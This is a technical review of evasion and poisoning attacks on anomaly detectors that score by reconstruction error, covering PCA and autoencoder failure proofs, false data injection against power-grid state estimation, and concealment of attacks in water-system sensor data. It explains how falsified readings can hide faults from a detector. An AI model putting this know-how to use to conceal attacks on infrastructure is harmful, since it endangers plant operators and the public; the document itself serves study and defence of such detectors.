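# Attacks on anomaly detectors that score by reconstruction error, and the defences against them

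## How does reconstruction error become an anomaly score, and why would anyone try to manipulate it?

Anomaly detection means finding the few observations in a body of data that do not belong with the rest, such as the sound of a failing machine in a factory or an intrusion in ordinary network traffic. Labelled examples of anomalies are usually scarce, and the next anomaly may look like none of the earlier ones, so a popular approach is to learn only what normal data look like. Engineers train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code, and they treat a large reconstruction error as a sign of an anomaly. An anomaly that the network rebuilds well will therefore get past the detector, and anyone who would gain from a wrong answer can try to exploit this.

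### From an input to an alarm

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder g turns an input x, a list of n numbers, into a code of d numbers, where d is smaller than n. The decoder h turns the code back into n numbers, the reconstruction x̂ = h(g(x)). The space of all possible codes is the latent space. Training adjusts both parts until the reconstructions of the training data come as close as possible to the originals. The difference between x and x̂, feature by feature, is the residual, and the usual anomaly score is its mean squared value, the reconstruction error:

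A(x) = (1/n) · [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²]

Some detectors use absolute differences instead of squares, which changes little in what follows. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older linear method, rebuilds data from the few directions in which they vary most, and its reconstruction error serves as a score in the same way.

For example, two flow meters on the same pipe might both read between 4 and 6 litres a second in normal operation and nearly agree. The best single number to encode the two readings is their average, which the decoder outputs for both. The reconstruction error is then a quarter of the squared gap between the readings. The detector raises an alarm when this error exceeds a threshold. If clean data put the threshold at 0.04, a gap of up to 0.4 litres a second raises no alarm.

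| Readings | Code | Reconstruction | Error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 and 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 and 5.0 | 0.01 | no |
| 5.0 and 8.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 and 6.5 | 2.25 | yes |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 and 50 | 0 | no |

The detector raises no alarm at fifty litres a second, about ten times the normal flow, because the meters' readings match and the reconstruction is therefore perfect. A simple upper limit on the reading would catch it at once.

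Most designers set the threshold using the detector's errors on clean data. In *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), it is the 95th percentile of the errors on normal training data, so roughly one normal input in twenty will exceed it. *Enhancing Rover Mobility Monitoring* (2024), which describes a monitor for the Mars rover Curiosity, uses the 99.9th percentile. A detector that scores one input a second would raise about 4,300 false alarms a day at the 95th percentile and about 86 at the 99.9th.

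Others add a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean error. *Anomalous Communications Detection in IoT Networks Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2019) adds one standard deviation, measured on a held-out validation set. *Anomaly Detection of Particle Orbit in Accelerator using LSTM Deep Learning Technology* (2024) adds three, a multiple chosen because it performed best on the test data, which probably makes the reported results look better than they should. *Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation* (2025) flags the 5% of inputs with the highest errors instead of using a fixed threshold. This rule raises alarms even when there are no anomalies, and it misses an anomaly if enough other inputs have higher errors.

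*Canonical Polyadic Decomposition and Deep Learning for Machine Fault Detection* (2021) describes the choice of threshold as a compromise between detecting anomalies and limiting false detections. The threshold also determines how much room an attacker has, because raising it to reduce false alarms lets more inputs pass.

### Measures of detection

Recall is the share of true anomalies that the detector flags, and the false-negative rate is the share that it misses, so the two add up to 1. If 200 anomalies occur and the detector flags 170, recall is 0.85 and the false-negative rate is 0.15. Both depend on the threshold. If the threshold is low enough to flag every input, recall is 1, but the detector is useless because it no longer separates anomalies from normal data.

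The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) avoids this by taking every threshold into account. The curve plots recall against the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. An AUROC of 1 means that every anomaly scores higher than every normal input, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, anomalies tend to score lower than normal inputs.

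AUROC averages over all anomalies, so it is a rather poor measure of whether an attack succeeded. An intruder who perfectly disguises 10 anomalies out of 200 lowers it by at most 0.05, but may have needed only one to go undetected. Recall on the manipulated inputs, at the operator's threshold, is closer to what the attacker cares about.

### The assumption that training never tests

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, call the setting semi-supervised when the training set holds only normal examples, and unsupervised when it mixes normal and anomalous examples without labels. A network trained on mixed data learns to reconstruct the anomalies as well as the normal examples. If it still reconstructs some anomalies poorly, their high errors raise any threshold that the designer computes from the same data. In a poisoning attack, an attacker deliberately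 adds anomalies to the training data.

Even with clean data, the method assumes that the network will reconstruct anomalies worse than normal data. The usual argument for this is that the code is short. According to *Quantitative Analysis of Proxy Tasks for Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026), this bottleneck forces the network to prioritise the dominant patterns of normal sound over irregular ones, so better reconstruction of normal data should separate anomalies more clearly. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) describes the ideal case, in which an input's error rises as its probability density under the training data falls, so that every sufficiently improbable input scores above the threshold.

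Nothing in ordinary training forces a model to reconstruct anomalies poorly. The training loss is an average over normal examples only. As Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, this constrains the model on normal samples but sets no bound on what else it can reconstruct.

Sometimes the assumption works well enough, as in astronomy, where stars can't alter their light to lower their anomaly scores. *Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra* (2026) used ten autoencoders to score 6,522 spectra. The models reproduced the common spectral lines well, and the astronomers selected objects that several models reconstructed badly as candidates for a closer look.

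Yamaç and colleagues give a case where reconstruction error fails outright as an anomaly score. They trained a plain autoencoder on high-quality images and tested it on 16 sets of degraded ones. Its average AUROC was 0.504, about the same as guessing, though results varied widely: 1.000 on added noise, 0.568 on blur, 0.440 on rain and 0.295 on underwater images. The network rebuilt clean images very well, at 63.04 decibels on the usual logarithmic scale of image fidelity, where higher is better. But it rebuilt the most heavily blurred images almost as well, at 62.72 decibels, so the error barely separated them from clean ones.

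A variational autoencoder, which encodes each input as a probability distribution over codes, reconstructed heavily blurred images more accurately than clean ones. Its fidelity rose from 27.59 decibels on clean images to 37.01 on the most heavily blurred, roughly a ninefold fall in mean squared error. This is probably because such models reproduce coarse structure better than fine detail, which blur removes. Its AUROC on blur was 0.133. Yamaç and colleagues were promoting their own method, so they benefit from a weak baseline, but a reversal of that size is hard to attribute to poor tuning.

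Designers cannot count on spotting such failures during training. In experiments on handwritten digits, Bouman and Heskes saw regions where the error was wrongly low disappear after one pass through the data and return after the next. Whether the problem appeared depended on the random seed and on which digits counted as normal. Bouman and Heskes conclude that without anomalies to test on, nobody can accurately judge whether a network will fail on future data.

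### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Reconstruction error is a measurable proxy for the property the operator cares about. The best-known statement of how proxies fail comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He was referring to the relation between the money supply and the economy. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, cites a comparison of developed economies in which the monetary aggregate each country targeted behaved differently from its other aggregates.

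*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures known as Goodhart's law into four kinds. In its basic model, a regulator has a true goal G but can see only a metric M, and admits every state in which M reaches some cutoff. The model applies fairly naturally to a detector if G is how normal an input really is and M is the negative of its reconstruction error. The admitted states are then the inputs that pass without an alarm.

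Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise, and it affects every inexact metric to some degree. If M equals G plus a random error, the inputs with the highest M score high partly by chance, so their G is on average lower than their M. This is why a real fault that happens to leave a small residual passes the detector.

In the extremal variant, selection reaches a region where the old relation between M and G no longer holds. The reading of 50 litres a second is one example, and Bouman and Heskes give another. They trained an autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, searched that space for points with low error, and decoded one into an image that resembles none of the three digits. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal training image was 8.47. They also prove that, for linear models, perfectly reconstructed anomalies exist at any distance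 from the training data.

In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a builder who relies on a wind-speed model to site windmills, which then alter the wind. Similarly, a plant operator who smooths the sensor signals to get rid of false alarms lowers the reconstruction error without improving the plant's condition.

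Adversarial Goodhart requires another party who has different goals and knows which metric the regulator will use. That party can use any of the other mechanisms, so the categories overlap. The image that resembles no digit is an extremal failure if it occurs by accident and an adversarial one if an intruder searches for it. Poisoning fits these categories less well because the attacker alters M itself, which the basic model takes as given.

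Goodhart has since applied the law to machine learning himself. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies a linear prediction model that a statistician fits to clean data, and people who later alter their own data, at a cost, to get a more favourable prediction. If the cost grows with the square of the alteration, each person shifts a feature by β/c, where β is the feature's weight in the model and c measures how costly it is to change. People therefore alter a feature more when the prediction is more sensitive to it and when changing it costs less. An attacker faces much the same trade-off with an anomaly detector, although the detector's score is not linear.

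Goodhart's law offers a way to interpret the evidence but proves nothing about any particular detector. Goodhart described it as "a throwaway line in a speech" in an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, call it an informal principle and measured how often it holds for simulated agents that learn to maximise an imperfect reward. True performance rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), whether the effect appears depends on how the goal relates to the error in the proxy and how the proxy behaves at its extremes, but that analysis does not cover malicious players. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used four variants of the law to interpret experiments on language models, but excluded the adversarial one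 because the models of the time were too weak to manipulate anything. The adversarial variant matters for intrusion detectors from the start because they have human opponents.

### The attacker's goal, access, knowledge and limits

Attackers usually want to hide something. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) addresses intruders who modify malicious traffic so that its anomaly score changes but the traffic still does harm. An attacker may instead try to cause so many false alarms that the operator raises the threshold or ignores them. Under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), a hidden anomaly would be an integrity violation, while enough false alarms to leave people without a working detector would be an availability breakdown.

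Attackers do try to fool machine-learning systems that are in use. NIST reports that the identity-checking service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020. It also reports that researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. NIST does not describe either system as scoring by reconstruction error, but the phishing case shows that attackers need not use sophisticated methods.

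An attacker who controls inputs at test time can attempt evasion, and one who controls part of the training data can attempt poisoning.

The more an attacker knows about the detector, the easier the attack. A white-box attacker knows the model and its parameters. Suppose the flow meters read 5 and 8, and the attacker controls only the meter reading 5. Knowing the rule, the attacker can work out that any report from 7.6 to 8.4 will pass. A black-box attacker has to find that range by trial, or build a substitute model and hope that what fools it also fools the real one. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against classifiers, but in a control room each failed trial may set off an alarm. White-box access is a strong assumption, but it is studied mainly because, as NIST explains, it tests a system against the worst case.

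The last element is what the attacker may change. Researchers usually express this as a perturbation budget ε, the largest permitted change to an input. Evasion means finding a change δ, no larger than ε, that brings A(x + δ) under the threshold. With a budget of 1, the attacker at the flow meter can report at most 6, so the error is still 1.0 and the alarm sounds. Hiding the mismatch requires a budget of 2.6. Causing a false alarm takes a much smaller change. When the meters read 5.1 and 4.9, raising the higher reading by slightly more than 0.2 is enough.

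A single number, however, rarely describes the real limits on what an attacker can change. In images, ε is kept small so that people do not notice the change. Network traffic has to remain valid, and the attack it carries has to keep working. NIST cites two studies in which methods from continuous domains, applied to network-security data, produced examples that could not occur in practice. A small ε therefore does not show that an attack is feasible. Some large changes may also be feasible, since an intruder may be able to alter the timing of packets considerably without breaking anything.

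## Why can a detector reconstruct anomalies it has never seen?

An autoencoder can reconstruct anomalies that were never in its training data, as well as learn to reconstruct ones that were. For example, the flow-meter detector described earlier accepts a change of any size as long as both readings change by the same amount. That detector is PCA in two dimensions, and PCA has the same weakness in any number of dimensions.

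### PCA accepts points at any distance

Suppose the designer subtracts the mean from the data and writes each input x as a row of n numbers. PCA finds d perpendicular directions of length one, so the matrix V with these directions as its columns satisfies VᵀV = I, the identity matrix. The code of x is xV, and its reconstruction is x̂ = xVVᵀ.

Now take any point a in the learned subspace, which means that a = cVᵀ for some list c of d numbers. Its reconstruction is

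aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

so its reconstruction error is exactly zero. Nothing in this argument limits the size of c. If every training point lies within a distance R of the origin, a point in the subspace of length R + δ is at least δ away from all of them, and δ can be as large as we like. Bouman and Heskes, who follow a 1988 analysis by Bourlard and Kamp, reach the same result by starting at the edge of the projected training data and moving outwards along the subspace.

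For example, suppose the normal data lie on the diagonal of a plane, between (−5, −5) and (5, 5). PCA reconstructs the point (3, 1) as (2, 2), the nearest point on the diagonal. The residual is (1, −1), and the mean squared error is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. PCA reconstructs (100, 100) exactly because it is also on the diagonal, so its error is 0. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag (3, 1), which is 1.4 units from the normal data, and pass (100, 100), which is 134 units away.

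PCA splits every input into a part that lies in the subspace and a part perpendicular to it, and only the perpendicular part contributes to the error. The point (103, 101) therefore has an error of 1, just like (3, 1). Moving an input along the subspace, however far, neither raises nor lowers its error.

### The same result in power grids

Power engineers had this problem before anyone trained an autoencoder on their data. The control centre of a grid estimates quantities such as voltage angles, known as state variables, from a larger number of meter readings. In the simplified linear model that engineers often use, the readings are z = Hs + e, where s holds the state variables and e the meter errors. The matrix H depends on the layout of the grid and the impedances of its lines. The centre estimates the state by weighted least squares,

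ŝ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W gives more weight to more accurate meters. It then compares the readings with those that the estimate implies, and it suspects bad data if the length of the residual z − Hŝ exceeds a threshold. The formula for ŝ acts as an encoder and H as a decoder, although both come from physics instead of training.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker can add Hc to the readings, for any c, without changing the residual. The new estimate is

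(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = ŝ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c = ŝ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(ŝ + c) = z − Hŝ.

The estimated state shifts by c, but the residual stays the same, so the false readings pass whenever the true ones would have. Lowering the threshold does not help, for the same reason. For the two flow meters, H is a column of two ones. A shift of c = 45 turns readings of 5.1 and 4.9 into 50.1 and 49.9, and the reconstruction error stays at 0.01.

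Engineers already had methods for finding several bad readings that mask one another. Liu and colleagues point out that all these methods rely on the same residual test to detect that something is wrong, so the attack also evades them.

The attacker needs to know H, and must control every meter where Hc is not zero and change its reading before the centre uses it. An attacker with access to only some of the meters needs a c that makes Hc zero at all the others, and such a c may not exist. But in simulations on a standard test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, controlling 10 meters was usually enough to put a chosen error into one state variable. Liu and colleagues concede that a grid's configuration is hard to obtain. They also prove the result only for the linear model, which describes power flow less accurately than a non-linear one.

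### Linear autoencoders and data in several groups

An autoencoder without activation functions is linear, and training it does not remove the problem. Bouman and Heskes use Baldi and Hornik's 1989 proof that such a network, at the lowest possible training error, encodes the data in the same subspace as PCA. Its encoder is VC and its decoder is C⁻¹Vᵀ, for some invertible matrix C. Multiplying the two cancels C, so the reconstruction is again xVVᵀ and the PCA proof applies unchanged. Extra linear layers make no difference because their matrices multiply into one.

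Bias terms, the constants that a network adds at each layer, can move the region of inputs with zero reconstruction error but do not shrink it. Bouman and Heskes show that the best biases subtract the training mean before encoding and add it back after decoding, so the region passes through the mean instead of the origin.

All these errors involve extrapolation, since the anomaly lies beyond the normal data. A linear model can also fail by interpolation, when the anomaly lies between groups of normal data. Yamaç and colleagues prove that a linear model that reconstructs several normal groups perfectly must also reconstruct every sum of points from those groups.

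Suppose a plant has two pumps and runs only one at a time. Three sensors measure the flow through pump A, pump B and a drain that is normally dry. Normal readings look like (a, 0, 0) or (0, b, 0). A linear autoencoder needs a code of two numbers to reproduce both patterns, and it will then reproduce (a, b, 0), the reading when both pumps run, just as well. It can raise an alarm only when water enters the drain. If every anomaly consisted of both pumps running, its AUROC would be 0.5.

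Shortening the code to one number causes false alarms, because the model can no longer reproduce both normal patterns. Only a non-linear model can reproduce the two lines without also reproducing the plane between them, and nothing in ordinary training requires it to leave the plane out.

### Non-linear networks

Most autoencoders in use are non-linear because they apply an activation function after each layer, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Bouman and Heskes prove that the extrapolation failure still occurs in one simple case. If the normal data lie on the diagonal, a network with a single ReLU unit can reconstruct them perfectly by using a bias that keeps the unit's input positive for the whole training set. The unit is then linear on the training data and on everything further out in the same direction,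 so a point like (100, 100) again has zero error.

The paper gives no proof for larger ReLU networks, but it suggests a mechanism. Beyond the edge of the data, no further units switch on or off, so the network becomes a linear map. How far the low error extends depends on how well the encoder and decoder happen to match in that region.

To test this, Bouman and Heskes trained small networks that compressed each data point into a code of a single number. The data were artificial and two-dimensional, with 100 points in each cluster or curve. They counted a mean squared error below 0.1 as a near-perfect reconstruction. As the alternative to ReLU, they used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off for large positive and negative inputs.

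| Training data | Activation | Layer sizes | Where the error was wrongly low | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | ReLU | 2-5-1-5-2 | Well outside the cluster | Extrapolation |
| Two clusters | ReLU | 2-5-1-5-2 | Between the clusters | Interpolation |
| Noisy parabola | ReLU | 2-5-1-5-2 | Large areas beyond the data | Extrapolation |
| Noisy parabola | ReLU | 2-100-20-1-20-100-2 | Large areas beyond the data | Extrapolation |
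| One cluster | Sigmoid | 2-5-1-5-2 | Nowhere notable | None |
| Two clusters | Sigmoid | 2-5-1-5-2 | Along a line between the clusters | Interpolation |

With one cluster of normal data, a ReLU network had a lower reconstruction error far outside the cluster than in much of the area the cluster occupied. The sigmoid network avoided this because its units level off. With two clusters, however, the sigmoid network had a line of low error where the units responsible for each cluster overlapped. Many points on that line had a lower error than a good part of the normal data, though none had a lower error than all of it. Sigmoid units are therefore safer against extrapolation, but designers mostly use ReLU because sigmoid units make deep networks hard to train.

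Both kinds of failure also appeared in images. Bouman and Heskes trained convolutional autoencoders, whose layers apply the same small filters across the whole image, on handwritten digits. The networks had two convolutional layers on each side of a two-dimensional latent space and used ReLU units except for a sigmoid at the output. The network trained on 4s, 5s and 7s produced an image that resembled no digit. This image came from outside the region of the latent space that held the training digits' codes, so this failure was extrapolation.

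A second network, trained on 0s and 1s, failed by interpolating between the two classes. At the border between them, Bouman and Heskes found a very small area of low error that decoded into a mixture of a 0 and a 1. The mixture had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error on any normal training image was 1.61. These figures must be sums over pixels, because an average of squared differences between values from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1.

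The same network also had low error in a sparsely populated area at the edge of the 1s. Images decoded from there were unusually slanted 1s, which most people would accept as normal. A detector has to generalise in this way, or it would flag every new example of normal data. But reconstruction error alone does not distinguish a slanted 1 from an image that is not a digit.

These experiments show that low-error anomalies exist and that searching the latent space can find them. They don't show how often anomalies that nobody designed will have low error, and Bouman and Heskes give no failure rate across networks. Yamaç and colleagues partly addressed this in 2026 by rebuilding the 4, 5 and 7 detector with the same two-dimensional code and testing it on the other seven digits, where its AUROC was 0.866. A detector of this design can therefore rank ordinary anomalies fairly well and still assign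 almost no error to an image designed to fool it.

Among ordinary digits, the 8s had large reconstruction errors but the 1s had small ones. According to Yamaç and colleagues, a 1 lies close to the combinations of 4s, 5s and 7s that the network can produce, much as the two-pump reading lies in the plane between the single-pump readings. Lengthening the code from two numbers to nine raised the AUROC to 0.893.

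### Does the network learn to copy its input?

A common explanation in recent work is that the network has learned to copy its input. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) calls this an "identical shortcut", and others call it an identity shortcut. The 2022 paper gives the example of a single layer with as many outputs as inputs, y = xw + b. Training pushes y towards x, which the layer can achieve by making w the identity matrix and b zero. It then returns every input unchanged, normal or anomalous. A convolutional layer can do the same.

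You et al. draw their evidence from MVTec-AD, a collection of industrial images in 15 categories. They trained three kinds of network on normal images from all the categories at once, to reconstruct features that a pretrained network had extracted from the images. The training error kept falling, but the AUROC peaked and then dropped sharply. When they trained a separate fully connected network for each category, the AUROC kept rising as the error fell. The problem therefore seems to become severe when one model has to cover many kinds of normal data.

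*Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (Cai, Chen and Cheng, 2024) replied that this explanation overlooks the bottleneck. Suppose a layer of D numbers feeds a code of d numbers, from which the next layer restores D numbers. If the layers are linear, they copy their input only when the product of their weight matrices, W₁W₂, equals the D-by-D identity matrix. That gives D² equations in 2Dd unknown weights, from which Cai and colleagues conclude that copying is impossible when d is less than D/2.

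*ShortcutBreaker* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger argument that also covers non-linear layers. If encoding and then decoding returned every x unchanged, the derivative of the whole map would be the D-by-D identity matrix, which has rank D. But that derivative is the product of the decoder's derivative and the encoder's, so its rank cannot exceed d, the length of the code. A detector whose code is shorter than D therefore cannot copy every input, and the limit of D/2 is unnecessary.

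The reply is correct, but a network that cannot copy every input may still copy many anomalies. The PCA detector on the diagonal compresses two numbers into one, so it cannot be the identity, yet it reproduces (100, 100) exactly. Cai and colleagues themselves saw their networks reconstruct some abnormal regions. Tang and colleagues say that ruling out the identity is only a first step, because detection depends on the gap between normal and anomalous scores. Bouman and Heskes chose a two-dimensional latent space for their digit experiments to rule out the identity, but the failures still occurred.

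A better reason to choose the code length carefully is that it affects performance. Cai and colleagues argue that the code should carry all the information in normal images and none that is specific to lesions. They tested codes of different lengths on two sets of chest X-rays (RSNA and VinDr-CXR) and two sets of brain scans (Brain Tumor and BraTS2021). These are some of the AUROCs:

| Code length | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | BraTS2021 |
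|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |

The best length was 4 for both sets of X-rays, 32 for one set of brain scans and 16 for the other. A length of 4 would have been a poor choice for the Brain Tumor images. Cai and colleagues found the best lengths by testing on labelled anomalies, which a designer would not normally have, and they acknowledge this limitation. Even the best length did not make the detector reliable, since it reached only 0.613 on VinDr-CXR.

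*Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (Yong and Brintrup, 2022) removes the bottleneck by making the code at least as long as the input, or by adding skip connections, which carry data from the encoder to the decoder without passing through the code. A network that copied everything would have zero error on every input and an AUROC of 0.5. With photographs of objects and animals as normal data and house numbers as anomalies, the best AUROC was 0.696 with a bottleneck and 0.849 without one.

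Skip connections produced nearly all of that gain, since the best result from a longer code alone, among networks of finite size, was 0.699. On another pair of datasets, with clothing as normal data and handwritten digits as anomalies, adding skip connections lowered a plain autoencoder's AUROC from 0.986 to 0.912, and lengthening the code as well lowered it to 0.858. These results are good evidence that networks do not automatically learn to copy when they have room to do so, but weaker evidence that removing the bottleneck is a good idea.

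Whether a network learns to copy its input depends heavily on its architecture. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained networks without bottlenecks to reproduce 60,000 handwritten digits, then tested them on other kinds of images. A 20-layer convolutional network copied these reasonably closely, but the fully connected networks did not. When trained on a single image, convolutional networks of up to five layers still learned to copy their input fairly accurately, while very deep ones produced the training image whatever the input.

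The fully connected network in You et al. showed signs of copying, probably because it applied the same weights to the features at every location in the image, which makes it equivalent to a simple convolutional network. Zhang et al. connected every pixel to every unit, so their fully connected networks had to learn to copy each pixel separately.

Papers from 2026 still give this explanation, though often in a looser sense. Hoang, Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *BoRAD*, attribute the shortcut to excess capacity and say that compression alone does not remove it, because training never defines what the model must reject. According to *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026), language models that reconstruct monitoring data are also susceptible because they have so many parameters. Both papers mean that the model nearly copies its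 input, preserving anomalies along with normal data, which the proofs about exact copying do not rule out. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether "identity" includes near-copies.

Yamaç and colleagues report two results that fit the looser sense. They trained a second autoencoder on the codes of the first, using only reconstruction error, and it did not improve detection, which they attribute to the second network's ability to copy its input. Also, as described earlier, their plain autoencoder came close to copying blurred photographs, though not noisy ones.

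### Shared features and the learned surface

Sharp photographs contain the smooth patches and soft edges that make up a blurred photograph, but not the texture of random noise. This fits another explanation, which Bouman and Heskes credit to 2021 work on variational autoencoders by Havtorn and colleagues. On this view, a network learns low-level features such as edges and textures, and it can reconstruct an anomaly that consists of the same features in a different arrangement. This would also help explain the low errors on the digit 1, since 4s and 7s contain similar strokes.

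If this is right, a model trained on a narrow range of images should reconstruct fewer unfamiliar ones. *The model is the message* (2025) describes a small test in which convolutional autoencoders trained on images from the MastCam camera received a picture of a sunflower. They mapped it to patterns they had already learned rather than reproducing it faithfully. A single image shows only that autoencoders do not always reconstruct unfamiliar inputs, but the result fits You and colleagues' finding that the problem grows when a model is trained on many categories.

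Shared features explain why ordinary anomalies might have low error. They explain less well the reading of 50 litres a second or the two-pump fault, where the problem is geometric. Bouman and Heskes, following work that includes papers by Denouden and colleagues in 2018 and Yoon and colleagues in 2021, look at the surface formed by all possible decoder outputs. For PCA, this surface is the learned subspace. An input's error is at least its distance from the surface, so only inputs on the surface can have zero error.

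The decoder's output surface explains both extrapolation and interpolation. With ReLU units, the surface can continue in a straight line past the last of the training data, so the detector can extrapolate. Interpolation occurs because the decoder is continuous, so moving smoothly from the code of a 0 to the code of a 1 must produce intermediate images, some of which are neither digit. The identity shortcut is the extreme case, in which the surface fills the whole input space. Shared features are one reason the surface may pass close to real anomalies.

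Even an input on the surface can have a high error if the encoder does not assign it a code that decodes back to it. PCA always assigns such a code, but a non-linear encoder may not. Bouman and Heskes also warn that, because many inputs share the same code, a real input can have a high error even when its code falls in a low-error area of their latent-space maps.

The shape of the surface also depends on the network's design. In *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data*, Diop and Plantevit (2026) build the code from learned ranges of each feature, so inputs far outside all of those ranges get nearly the same reconstruction. Therefore, only some detectors that score by reconstruction error extrapolate without limit.

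Bouman and Heskes recommend that designers search their own detectors for low-error anomalies before relying on them. A two-dimensional latent space is small enough to decode every point on a grid and measure the error of each result. For latent spaces with more dimensions, where a grid would be far too large, they suggest following the gradient of the error to points where it is low. An attacker with white-box access could run the same search, but would also need the result to do what the original anomaly was meant to do.

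## How well can an attacker hide an anomaly in sensor or network data?

An attacker who disguises an attack must still preserve its harmful effect, such as keeping a valve open or sending the packets needed to scan a network. In experiments with data from a real water-distribution testbed, falsifying the readings from a single controller cut a detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12. Results for network traffic are harder to interpret, because many published attacks alter the detector's input features without showing that anyone could send the corresponding packets.

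### Lowering the error under constraints

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, write the attacker's problem as

minimise (1/n) · [(x̂₁ − x₁ − δ₁)² + … + (x̂ₙ − xₙ − δₙ)²]

Here x̂ is the detector's reconstruction of the changed input x + δ. The attacker can change only the features they control, and must compute δ before the next reading is due. They don't need to find the true minimum, because any error below the threshold is enough to avoid detection.

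In an industrial plant, falsifying sensor readings doesn't stop the physical damage, so the attacker is limited mainly by which readings they can falsify. A network monitor inspects the attack traffic itself, so an attacker who alters that traffic to avoid detection must ensure that it still works as an attack.

Most research on evasion concerns classifiers. An attacker fools a classifier by lowering the probability it gives the correct class, which usually means raising the loss that training minimised. To evade an autoencoder, the attacker has to lower the loss instead. Flatscher, Stojanović and Özdenizci (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Anomaly Detection-Based IDS in OT Environments*, adapted a standard attack on classifiers by multiplying its gradient by −1. Even with the gradient reversed, the problem differs because an autoencoder's input is also the target its output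 has to match, whereas a classifier's correct label stays fixed while the attacker alters the input. Changing one sensor's reading therefore changes both that target and the reconstructions of the other sensors.

Suppose three sensors normally agree, the detector reconstructs each as the mean of all three, and the threshold is 3. A fault drives the first sensor to 5 while the others stay at 1. The attacker cannot falsify the first sensor's reading.

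| Readings | Sensors falsified | Reconstruction of each | Error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1 | None | 2.33 | 3.56 | yes |
| 5, 3, 1 | Second | 3 | 2.67 | no |
| 5, 0, 1 | Second | 2 | 4.67 | yes |
| 5, 5, 5 | Second and third | 5 | 0 | no |

If the attacker reports v for the second sensor, the error is 8/3 + (2/9)(v − 3)². The error is lowest, about 2.67, when v is 3, halfway between the two readings that the attacker cannot change. Any value from about 1.8 to 4.2 passes. If the threshold were 2.5, an attacker who controlled only the second sensor could not hide the fault. An attacker who controlled both the second and third sensors could hide it at any threshold.

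The third row of the table shows what happens if all three sensors read 0 last night and the attacker replays last night's value for one of them. The replayed reading is normal on its own, but it makes the anomaly more conspicuous because it disagrees with the other two readings.

The number of sensors an attacker must falsify depends on how the sensors are correlated. Suppose the third sensor were unrelated to the others, and the detector reconstructed the first two as their mean and the third as itself. The readings 5, 5 and 1 would then have no error, so falsifying one sensor would be enough. The number also depends on which sensors the attacker controls, because someone who could falsify the first would only need to report 1.

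### Experiments on two water systems

Erba and colleagues tested these ideas on two water-distribution systems. BATADAL is a simulated town network, created for a competition in 2016 and 2017, with 43 sensor and equipment readings every 15 minutes. The data cover a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. Some of the original attack data contained falsified readings, so the researchers simulated the attacks again without that falsification. WADI is a physical testbed in Singapore with tanks, pumps and valves. The researchers used 82 of its readings, taken every second over 14 normal days and two days with 15 attacks.

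The target was an autoencoder detector published in 2018. It sets its threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the errors on normal data and raises an alarm when the average error over a short window exceeds that threshold. The window was 45 minutes for BATADAL and one minute for WADI. When the attacks were not concealed, the detector had a recall of 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI, and it raised false alarms on about 1% of normal moments in each dataset.

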